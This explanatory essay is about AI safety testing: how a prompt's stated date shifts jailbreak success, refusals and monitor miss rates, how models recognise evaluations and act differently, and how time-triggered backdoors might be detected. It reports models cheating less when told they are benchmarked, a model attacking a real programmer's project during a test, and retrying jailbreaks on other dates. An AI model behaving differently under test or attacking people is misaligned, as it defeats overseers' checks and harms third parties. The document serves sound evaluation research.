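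In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots from three companies to rate the same policies twice a day for 30 days. Three changes in the services shifted the ratings with little or no sign to users. When Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface, its chatbot's average confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale and stayed there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral ratings on five days in September, for no known reason. A tester who compared one of those days with a normal one could easily have mistaken the difference for an effect of the date.

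In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. One theory was that it had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this by changing only the date in the system prompt. According to the figures Willison published, the average length of 477 answers to a programming task was 4,298 with a May date, compared with 4,086 for another 477 answers with a December date. The December answers were about 5% shorter, and by a standard statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in four million.

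The AI researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce Lynch's result with a sample of 240. He also objected that answer lengths do not follow the bell curve that Lynch's test assumes (Science Times, 2023). That assumption matters little with samples this large, so the failed replication is stronger evidence against the result. If Arawjo collected 240 answers for each month, he would have had about a 95% chance of detecting a difference as large as Lynch's. CIO Dive reported that other users also had trouble reproducing the effect, and that the computer scientist Matei Zaharia thought it could be due to chance.

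The newer studies find differences between almost any two dates, so a real difference between two prompts would not prove that the model slows down in winter. If models had learned a December slump from human writing, different models should tend to do badly on the same dates, but in the tests covering all of 2024 they did not. Zahran and colleagues found that December and January dates changed the wording of the Llama models' answers the most, but did not significantly reduce accuracy. The larger change in wording could be because January is the month farthest from their July comparison date, or because both months are next to the December 2023 cutoff stated in the Llama template.

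### Attacks, refusals and a monitor

Zahran and colleagues also tested whether the stated date affects safety. They took 786 jailbreak prompts, made with six attack methods, that had worked on the smaller of their two Llama models when the stated date was April 26, 2026. All 786 worked again when rerun with that date. With nine other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% still worked.

This does not mean the model was safer on the other dates. The researchers chose these prompts because they worked on the April date, so the number that worked on any other date could only be the same or lower. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 prompts, and each works on a random half of all dates. About 500 will work on the April date. On a July date, about 250 of those will still work, and so will about 250 of the prompts that failed in April. The total is still about 500, but testing only the prompts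 that worked in April would show a drop to about 250. Zahran and colleagues describe this selection problem. They tested only prompts that had already worked, so their results don't show how many failed attacks would have succeeded on another date.

Whether a prompt fails on a given date seems to depend more on chance than on the date itself. About 54% of the prompts failed on at least one of eight randomly chosen dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. Other small changes had similar effects. In a pilot with 32 of the prompts, processing them four at a time instead of one at a time made nine fail.

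In the example, a tester who tries all 1,000 prompts on one date finds 500 that work. Trying them again on a second date raises the total to about 750. An attacker can do the same by waiting a day and trying again.

Prompts not selected by their outcome give a fairer picture. The experiment tested all six models on 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 100 unsafe ones. At plausible dates, no model's refusal rate changed significantly for either kind, but only a fairly large change would have counted as significant. The test would have missed a model that stopped refusing five of the 100 unsafe prompts and changed in no other way. The experiment makes a large effect on refusals unlikely, but it can't measure failure rates near 1 in 100,000.

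The last safety test was of an activation monitor, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state to detect harmful prompts. Zahran and colleagues trained several versions and set each one's alarm threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts dated April 26, 2026 would trigger it. With that date, the simpler type missed an average of 2.4% of harmful prompts. With eight dates in mid-December and mid-January, it missed between 3.7% and 4.4%. Of the 346 harmful prompts in the test set, the number missed rose from about eight to as many as 15. The monitors still caught nearly all the jailbreaks in the test.

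The monitor result has weaknesses. The eight dates were the ones that most changed the model's output, and they fall in only two parts of the calendar. The averages cover the deeper half of the model's layers, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. Still, unlike in the attack results, the shift was consistently in one direction, so a company that sets its alarm threshold in April could have a weaker monitor in January without changing anything. Setting the threshold on prompts with many different dates would probably help.

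In the safety results for the smaller Llama model, the reference date is April 26, 2026 for the attacks and the monitor, and July 14, 2026 for the refusals.

| Measure | Reference date | Other dates in 2024–2026 | Implausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that worked | 100% | 68–85% | 34–58% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6% | 6–9% | up to 22% |
| Harmful prompts the monitor missed | 2.4% | 1.4–4.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
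| Harmless prompts the monitor flagged | 1.0% | 0.6–1.3% | 1.6–11.6% |

When the stated date was implausible, such as September 28, 1963, this model consistently refused more often and its monitor consistently raised more alarms.

### A search for the worst date

A few random dates might miss a particularly bad one. Zahran and colleagues therefore wrote a program to search for such dates among all combinations of a day from 1 to 31, a month and a year from 0 to 9999. That gives about 3.7 million strings, including impossible dates such as February 31.

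The program looked for the date that most changed the model's output on ordinary prompts. It measured the change as

D(d) = Σ wₜ · KL(Pₜ(d₀) ‖ Pₜ(d))

Here d₀ is the normal date and d is the date under test. Pₜ is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next word (or piece of a word) at position t of its answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. The weights wₜ are larger at the start of the answer because early differences affect everything after them.

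Running the model on all 3.7 million strings would have taken too long, so a program searched for the best ones. At each step, it used the model's gradients, which also guide training, to estimate D for every string, then ran the model on up to 512 of the most promising. It moved to the best of these and repeated the process, jumping to a different part of the calendar when it stopped making progress. After 50 steps, it had tried less than 1% of the strings. The researchers then measured accuracy on questions that the search had not used.

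Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The larger one's accuracy on academic questions fell from 70.8% to 34.4% when its prompt gave the date as January 17, 3846. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 28.1 points when the date given was May 1, 1342. Most of the loss came from refusals, not mistakes. Of the 36 questions that the model newly got wrong with the 3846 date, 33 had answers containing typical refusal phrases. Some answers cited the gap between the model's 2023 knowledge cutoff and the year 3846.

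Testing only one day per year would have missed these dates, because the damage depended on the full date. When the researchers kept the day at July 14 and tried about 50 years between 1 and 9999, the larger Llama model never lost more than 5.2 points on either benchmark. With July 14, 3846, its score on the academic questions rose by one point.

A working clock will not show the year 3846 during a model's lifetime, and plausible dates had much milder effects. Zahran and colleagues calculated D for all 1,096 real dates from 2024 to 2026 and tested accuracy on the six with the highest values for each model and benchmark. None caused a statistically significant loss. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because for most of the models a large change in output did not reliably predict a loss of accuracy. The search also used ordinary prompts, so it might miss a date that matters only for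 dangerous requests, including one that someone had deliberately trained the model to respond to.

### Noise, decay or a rule

Neither study shows results getting worse as the stated date moves further from the date of the test, as they would if the stated date caused decay. Among plausible dates, the effect looks mostly like noise that varies by model and prompt. A safety-relevant rule would push results in a consistent direction, and the closest thing to one at these dates is the monitor's higher miss rate in December and January. Both studies used fairly small test sets, so they could easily have missed a rule that affects only a few prompts.

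The earlier bounds on the March failure rate of the company's model assumed that the date does not affect whether the model fails. That assumption is false for individual prompts. Average scores stay within a few percentage points when the stated date changes, but a difference of that size is still thousands of times larger than a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

The company can avoid the assumption by giving each test conversation a random date from the period it wants to cover. If it spreads 300,000 conversations over the 270 days from June to March and finds no failures, the bound of 1 in 100,000 applies to the average failure rate over those dates, for June's mix of requests. But each date gets only about 1,100 conversations, so the rule of three gives a bound of about 1 in 370 for that date. The test could miss a model that fails once in 500 conversations on one day.

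It is better to keep the date the same when comparing models or repeating an earlier result. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, recording it with every result and reporting it alongside the other settings. They also suggest that developers test new models for date sensitivity before release. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues would remove the date from the template where possible, and otherwise fix and report it. In their tests, scores without a date were within the range they had seen across 2024. They found no date that suited every model, so the choice of date is arbitrary. Fixing the date makes a result repeatable, but it does not make the result valid for other dates.

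Testers may be unable to keep the stated date fixed if the provider inserts it. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulations set in the future, had this problem with GPT-5. OpenAI gave the model the real date, which revealed that the simulation was not real. In the comments on *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a reader suggested using the current date in the simulation. The testers replied that they could not then repeat the same test on later models. Another reply said that the API team mostly favoured letting developers override the date but had more urgent priorities. Testers can still ask the model for the current date, as Willison did, and record the answer with their results.

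## Can a test imitate a later date?

Typing a March date into a June test may be enough to imitate a March input when the date line is the only difference, as with the request for help with a cover letter. Many other March inputs will differ from the June ones in ways that changing the date line can't reproduce.

### What a faithful imitation would need

Suppose the model works as a coding agent and can see when each file in a project was last changed. If the prompt gives a date in March 2027 but the newest file is from June 2026, the dates don't fit a project that people supposedly work on every day. The tester can reset the file timestamps with a simple command, but the project's change history, log files and software versions also contain dates, and all of these have to agree. The web is harder to control. A search for the latest release of a program will return pages from June 2026, and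 some websites' security certificates will have expired by the stated date.

Agents sometimes examine such details. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. The model inspected a certificate to check whether it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It concluded that it had, although the whole exercise was a simulation. A careful imitation can therefore sometimes pass a technical check.

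A tester could also simulate the search results, but would then have to invent nine months of news. Invented news can show how the model handles unfamiliar events in general, but not how it will handle the drug shortage or the February event in the earlier examples, because nobody in June knows about them. Users' habits are just as hard to predict. By March, people may be giving the model longer tasks, connecting it to new tools and sharing prompts that get past its refusals.

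### The year a model gives and the year its verbs imply

Changing the date line may also change less inside the model than its answers suggest. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the answers. The other was to look at verb tenses. The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. After 1960, a model strongly favours "was" or "were". After a year far in the future, it favours "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first year y for which

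p(past tense | y) < p(present or future tense | y)

In 13 models that had completed only the first, general stage of training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

The researchers then tried to change both years with a system prompt. They trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on examples whose system prompt gave the current year as 2023, then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked, the model gave the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its tenses matched the new year in only six (1.7%). The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without this training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

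Other models varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B always gave the new year when asked, but its implied year matched in 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also always gave the new year when asked, and its implied year matched in 53.3% of cases. No other model's implied year matched in more than 40% of cases.

The year implied by a model's verb tense and the year it gives when asked seem to depend on different internal mechanisms. In a larger OLMo2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal state that determines whether a year counts as past or future. When they copied its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb tense changed to match. This resembles the way models recall facts about people or places. The researchers also disabled small parts of the network to see which ones affected the year a model gives when asked. Those parts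 varied with the wording and format of the question, so the researchers found no common mechanism.

The two years also come from different stages of training. The implied year comes from the general text used at the start, and the model learns to give a consistent current year only later, when it is trained to follow instructions. Editing the weights can change either year while leaving the other almost unchanged.

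The 1.7% figure makes prompting look less useful to a safety tester than it is, because the tester wants to move the date by months, while most of the 351 target years are decades or centuries from the end of the training data. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the implied year was also 2029, but when the prompt gave 2041, the implied year was 2024.

van Adrichem and colleagues did not test safety behaviour, and their result doesn't make a June test with a March date unfaithful. The released model will have the same mismatch in March. Its weights will still carry the implied year from its training, and software will still tell it the date in a line of text. What the result undermines is the inference that, because a model answers "2027" when asked, everything in it that depends on time has moved to 2027. Some behaviour might respond to a build-up of news and documents from a later period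 and ignore the date line. A clean test with a false date line would not rule that out.

### Telling a model that it is earlier

A tester could try to check the method on past dates by telling a model with knowledge up to 2026 that it is 2024 and treating 2025 as the unknown future. They could then see whether the test predicts how the model behaves on real material from 2025. This would work only if the model could set aside what it knows about 2025.

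In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. In one task, they told the model that today was a week, a month or a year before some unpredictable event, such as a disaster, and asked for the event's exact date. They counted a correct date as a leak of later knowledge. They used only events that the model could date correctly when they set no time limit, because a model can't leak a date it hasn't learned. The table gives the share of leaks, first with only the false date and then with an added instruction not to use later information.

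| Model | A week before | A month before | A year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3%, then 38.0% | 34.0%, then 9.5% | 12.1%, then 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3%, then 26.7% | 34.8%, then 5.3% | 27.9%, then 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4%, then 97.7% | 96.6%, then 94.4% | 86.1%, then 71.7% |

Asking Gemini to check its own answer for later knowledge worked much better than the instruction and cut its leak rate at one week to 20.0%. But no method worked on every task. When the models had to list notable research papers from before a given date, at least 38% of results showed leaks under every type of prompt.

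These models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The questions about events also make leaks more likely. They ask when something happened, although according to the prompt's date it hasn't happened yet, so the model has to disregard either the question or the date. The paper's sample question gives today's date as January 28, 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. It ran aground on January 13, so a correct answer would not be a leak.

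Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoided this problem by asking for forecasts. They gave three open-weight models the US interest rate, growth and inflation figures for a real date and asked for a forecast a year ahead. They then repeated the prompt with the same figures but changed the date to February 15, 2030. Both prompts told the model to use no knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction would have only the figures and general economics to go on, so the two sets of forecasts should match.

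The forecasts from the two versions did not match for any of the three models. The comparison used 100 forecasts for each version at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, and the differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the date given was November 15, 2008, the models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession, but when it was in 2030, they put more weight on inflation and forecast higher interest rates and growth. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave sensible reasons for its 2008 forecast without mentioning any real event. Only the comparison with 2030 suggested that it was using later knowledge, so reading a model's explanation is not a reliable way to detect a leak.

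A second version of the test moved the cutoff up to the real date, so the models could use everything known by then. The forecasts still differed. Some of the difference is justified, because training data that covers the pandemic should change how a model interprets the figures for May 2021. The difference also shows why accuracy on past dates can overstate accuracy on future ones, since the training data includes the background to 2021 but any information about 2030 has to come from the prompt.

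Eliseev and Seleznev also checked whether the models simply react to any change of date. They told the models to ignore anything after August 2025 and varied the stated date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Exceptions included growth forecasts from Qwen3 that varied with the season, and in a few cases the change was as large as in the main test.

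A model given a false past date still has knowledge of later events. A false future date avoids this problem, because the company's model wasn't trained on anything from March 2027. But the company can't validate the method by pretending that a new model is an old one. It needs an old model whose training really did end earlier, as in the proposal to replay dated prompts through stored weights.

### When the date gives the test away

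A later date can also reveal that a test is under way. Andon Labs published some of GPT-5 mini's reasoning from a business simulation. The simulation was set on August 10, 2026, but OpenAI's software gave the date as September 17, 2025. The model noted the conflict and considered asking the user whether to simulate a start in August. It then became suspicious of other details, remarking that the simulation seemed simplified, since suppliers would accept payment details by email and deliver to storage, and that the simulation would automatically deduct a two-dollar daily fee. Because these are a few selected excerpts, they show that a date conflict can expose a test but not how often it does.

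Most tests are easy to recognise even without a date conflict. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses in standard tests of mathematics, coding and alignment. They showed each complete transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts in each category as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people doing homework or informally trying out the model.

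Researchers can remove many of these clues. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test software that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took tasks from their institute's everyday use of Claude Code, ran them again in the test software, and asked three Claude models to tell the new transcripts from the originals. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models recognised the tests much more easily when a task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes.

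Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the environment from clues in the task. A date conflict is a clue in the environment, so a tester can in principle fix it, but an unusual task may look suspicious to the model however realistic its setting is. They argue that this suspicion matters less if the same task also occurs in real use, because it would look just as suspicious there.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting differently

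The 98.9% figure measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it thinks about being tested while it works. In the same study, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about how overseers would check or grade its work, gave 62% to 76% in alignment tests and 0.12% in real conversations.

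A newer model can recognise tests more often than its predecessor but mention them less. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

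Neither figure shows whether the model acts differently. To test that, researchers have to change what the model is told about the test while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

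OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They gave agents long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling an agent only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the rate in the other. The two results may be compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment also said that the benchmark measures behaviour, which hints at its purpose.

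Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Recognition can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer than it is, and a date conflict might do the same. An agent that decides it is in a business game might take risks with imaginary customers that it wouldn't take with real ones, while one that decides it is being checked might be unusually careful.

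Järviniemi and colleagues call these two beliefs simulation awareness and evaluation awareness. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never tried this, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more aware that the exercise tested alignment. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the models had become better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

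GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because it might have attacked less often if it had identified the targets as real. It attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its output stated that the tool results were fabricated.

Bad behaviour in a test cannot always be dismissed because the model described the situation as simulated. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer's project while describing the people involved as simulated. In a later reconstruction, it kept attacking even when its notes contained strong evidence that the programmer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

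This advice makes falsely dated tests more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the company's model helps with a crime in a test dated March, its doubt about the date is a weak defence, since a model can also wrongly doubt a real situation. If it refuses, it may have done so because it doubted the date.

### The dilemma and some ways around it

If the company tests only with June dates, it has to assume that the date makes no difference to apply the results to March. It can use March dates instead, but any detail that conflicts with them may let the model detect the test, and the results may then hold only for situations the model treats as artificial.

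A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so that only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If it recognises 99% of 300,000 test conversations with no failures, 3,000 remain, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises only the 26.8% in which it mentions being tested, the bound is about 1 in 73,000. The calculation should exclude the share of tests in which recognition changes the model's behaviour, which neither percentage measures.

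In plain chat, though, a false date may be hard to detect. A model whose training data ends in January 2026 has no direct knowledge of either June 2026 or March 2027, so it has little reason to find either date less believable. A conflict arises only if something else reveals the real date, such as the provider's software, a file or a search result. The provider controls its software, so it can keep the real date out of such tests. It can also measure any remaining effect by giving a detector the same transcripts with June and March dates and checking whether the detector labels more of the March versions as tests.

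Agents with tools are harder to deceive. One option is to use the recent past instead of imitating the future, because the evidence already exists. Williams and colleagues did this by replaying real conversations to forecast misbehaviour. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, far closer than the traditional alignment tests. Their simulated coding tools could also use the code as it stood on the original date, which is impossible for a future date because that code doesn't exist yet.

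Replay works best as a substitute for later inputs when the conversations took place after the model's training cutoff. In June 2026, a company whose model has a January cutoff has several months of conversations about events that aren't in the model's training data. The dates, news and users are real, so these conversations can show how the model handles changes in the world since its cutoff. Conversations from before the cutoff are less suitable because the training data may include how the events in them turned out, and the leaks in the earlier experiments suggest that this information can't be reliably kept out of the model's answers.

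Replay avoids the false date, but it includes only what people had already asked by June, so it doesn't imitate March. Williams and colleagues list several reasons later traffic could differ, including world events, new uses of the product, new tools from other companies and the time of year. A tester could change the date in replayed conversations to March, but many of them mention a recent match, a deadline or a price that would no longer fit. The tester can safely redate conversations without such details, but those are the least likely to reveal a problem with later events.

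A developer can also measure the gap between tests and real use instead of trying to eliminate it. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track it directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, replayed conversations, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If a model's test results had consistently matched its behaviour in use, the company could put more trust in its next set of tests, but that record would still cover only past dates.

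None of these methods would reliably catch a model that behaves well until a particular signal appears. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage when they tested the three Claude models and GPT-5, but they acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection, or that waits for some other trigger. A realistic setting helps catch the first kind of model, but to catch the second, the test must also contain the trigger.

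## Backdoors that wait for a date

A time-triggered backdoor is a hidden rule that takes effect at a certain time. Ordinary software has contained similar rules for decades, and analysts have some methods for finding them.

### Timers in malicious software

A logic bomb is hidden code that does something harmful once a set condition is met. For example, a programmer might write code that deletes their employer's files if their name disappears from the payroll. When the condition is a date, people often call the code a time bomb. The Jerusalem virus, discovered in 1987, was set to trigger on Friday the 13th.

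Analysts who find the date early can sometimes prevent the harm. The Sober.X worm, a program that spread by copying itself between computers, was due to download new instructions in January 2006. Antivirus researchers worked out the date and the web addresses it would use months ahead, and the companies running the web servers blocked those addresses. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) describes an attempt to automate this kind of work.

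Setting a test computer's clock forward is not enough to reveal every backdoor that waits for a date. The Kama Sutra worm deleted files on the third day of every month, but it checked the date only once after infecting a computer and once after each restart, with a 30-minute delay. If an analyst infects a test computer on January 1 and speeds up its clock so that a year passes in an hour, the worm checks the date on January 1, does nothing, and doesn't check again unless the computer restarts.

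Crandall and colleagues instead ran infected software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose clock they controlled. They made time pass slightly faster or slower and found the timers by looking for numbers in memory that changed faster or slower to match. Another program followed the timer values through the worm's calculations and recorded every comparison that affected what the worm did next. An analyst could then reverse the result of a comparison to see the worm's later behaviour without waiting for the date.

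They tried this on six real worms and found conditions on the day of the month in four. In Code Red, for example, they found comparisons with 20 and 28. The worm spread until the 20th of the month and then attacked the White House's internet address until the 28th. The method missed conditions on the month or year, and it found nothing useful in Kama Sutra or Sober.X. The researchers also did several steps by hand.

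The results depended on how realistic the simulation was. At first, nothing on the simulated network answered Code Red's attempts to connect, and the researchers wrongly concluded that the worm checked the date only once. Sober.X got the time from internet time servers instead of the computer's own clock, so the researchers had to simulate those servers too.

Language models can also carry date triggers, and Zahran and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers trained them in. A model's weights contain no explicit date comparison that an analyst could look up, so the analyst has to infer the rule from the model's responses or internal activity.

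### Telling a backdoor from drift and date sensitivity

Suppose a tester sends the company's model the same 1,000 prompts under many stated dates and plots the failure rate against the date. Drift can't affect this plot, because the prompts and the answer key stay the same. Ordinary date sensitivity should make the failure rate vary around a constant level, since the model starts to fail on some prompts at a given date and stops failing on others. A backdoor set for March 1 should produce a step in the plot, because the model would start to fail on many prompts at that date and keep failing on them at later dates.

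The earlier jailbreak results look like random variation, since very few of the attacks failed on all eight dates. A backdoor that switched on before the first of the eight dates would have changed the model's responses to most of the affected prompts on every date.

A sudden change in behaviour at a particular stated date would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor, because the model might have learned that a law takes effect that day. Unchanged behaviour across stated dates would only rule out a backdoor that responds to the stated date. A backdoor could instead respond to news of a later event, a value that nobody can calculate until later, or a combination of clues from which the model concludes that its situation has changed.

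### The argument that testing cannot certify

The case against certifying later behaviour by testing alone has three premises:

1. Every test takes place before some time t.
2. For any model that passes, there could be another that responds identically to every input available before t and harmfully to inputs that arrive afterwards.
3. A certificate for the period after t has to exclude that other model.

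If all three hold, test results from before t can't support the certificate. Call the safe model f and the backdoored one f*. Both would produce the same test results with the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(f* | results) / P(f | results) = P(f*) / P(f)

If the odds of f* against f were 1 to 1,000 before testing, they are still 1 to 1,000 after 300,000 clean conversations. This doesn't conflict with the rule of three's bound of 1 in 100,000, which applies only if the March and June conversations come from the same distribution.

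The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in lectures from 1953, included in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), using an invented word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but an emerald first examined after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. In the same way, a clean test result before March fits both "this model is safe" and "this model is safe until March".

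The definition of "grue" mentions a time, which can make the word seem artificial. Goodman replied that the definition of "green" would mention a time in a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen", a companion word that swaps the two colours. A speaker of that language would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The form of the definitions therefore doesn't show which pair of words is suitable for prediction.

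Goodman's own solution is to choose the hypothesis with the better entrenched predicate when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. A predicate is better entrenched if people have used it in many more past predictions, so he chooses "green", which has a long history of use, over "grue", which has none. This describes how people choose between predictions and doesn't try to justify the choice more deeply. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution fails to solve the problem.

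Entrenchment is also a weaker defence for software than for gemstones. People already use "harmless until a certain date" to describe programs because some programs are written to wait for a date, whereas nobody makes emeralds that change colour on one. However, a safe model and a backdoored model have different weights even if they respond identically before t, so someone who can examine the weights has evidence that the test results don't contain.

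### Which signals can testers supply early?

The second premise is about inputs "available before t", and testers can often write an input before it would arise naturally. If the backdoor depends on the date line, testers working in June can enter a later date there. If the rule applies to every date from March 1, 2027, a single date after that day is enough to trigger it, and testers don't need to guess the start date.

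Detecting a backdoor that responds only on one day, or only to one kind of request, takes more tests. Under the earlier plan of spreading 300,000 conversations over the dates from June to March, about 1,100 carry the date March 1. If the backdoor responds to every request on that day, the test will almost certainly reveal it. If it responds only to a kind of request found in one conversation in a thousand, the test has about a 67% chance of including at least one such conversation on that date. An agent might respond to the date only at a certain point in a task, as Kama Sutra's single date check suggests. Some models can also notice that a date is false.

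An unforeseeable event is harder for testers to include in a prompt, but it is also harder to use as a trigger. The weights are fixed before the event, so they can't contain a rule specific to it. Whoever planted the backdoor would need a more general rule, such as responding to any major news from after the training cutoff. Testers could try to trigger that rule with invented news, although it might not be convincing enough. The planter could instead choose a foreseeable possibility, such as a particular candidate winning an election. Testers can write a prompt about that result too, but there are far too many such possibilities to test them all.

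The argument is strongest for a value that nobody can yet calculate but anyone could check, such as the prime factors of a very large number. Finding the factors may be beyond anyone's ability in June, but once someone publishes them, checking them takes one multiplication. If a model changed its behaviour only on seeing the right factors, no tester in June could write the prompt that reveals the change, however many tests the company ran.

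*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who used digital signatures to construct a backdoor. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't, in any practical amount of time, find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This shows that such backdoors are possible for some machine learning models, not that they are likely in a language model.

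Crandall and colleagues had asked whether malware could count down to a date without letting an analyst predict it. They doubted that a hidden counter would be enough, because the analyst could run it faster. They considered it an open problem whether secure countdowns are possible without help from a trusted outside party.

A model might also conclude, without a planted rule, that its circumstances have changed. Suppose the company's model works as an agent and reads in March that the team overseeing it has closed. It might reason that nobody will check its work any more and start to ignore restrictions it had followed since June. The same documents might have had the same effect in June, so the second premise may be false here. But the testers don't know which documents, in which combination, would lead the model to that conclusion.

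The third premise depends on what a certificate requires. No amount of testing is enough if the certificate has to rule out a backdoor with certainty. If it only has to show that a backdoor is improbable, the company can rely on other evidence, but it has to say what that evidence is.

### How likely is a backdoor?

One reply to the argument is that a time-triggered backdoor is very unlikely unless someone plants it. Training adjusts a model's weights according to its performance on training examples. A switch for March 1, 2027 that never operates during training does not affect that performance, so training does not favour it. This is a good reason not to worry about arbitrary trigger dates in a model from a trustworthy developer.

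It is less reassuring about a model that behaves differently when it sees signs that training is over, because those signs may go together with others that did matter in training. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for this possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. They describe an advanced system that learns to cooperate only when subtle cues indicate that it is in training. A later date could be a sign that training is over.

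The probability also depends on who has had access to the model. A company that downloads a model usually can't check everything that earlier developers did to it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that backdoor-like behaviour could result from malicious changes to a model or its production process, or from innocent failures.

A developer who controls the training data can search it for examples in which the right response seems to change after a certain date. This could find a rule that testing would miss, because the examples that taught the rule may contain the trigger. However, the search covers only the data the developer has, so if the developer started from another company's model, it could miss a backdoor that came with that model.

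### Searching for unknown triggers

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that earlier backdoor detection methods assume either a certain form of trigger or labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Someone checking a model in June for an unknown March trigger doesn't know what form the trigger takes and has no labelled examples.

Microsoft's scanner for models with publicly available weights doesn't require the user to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It tries to get the model to reproduce memorised training examples, which may include the ones that taught it the backdoor. It then tests fragments of these examples as possible triggers, looking for characteristic changes in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect each word.

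According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

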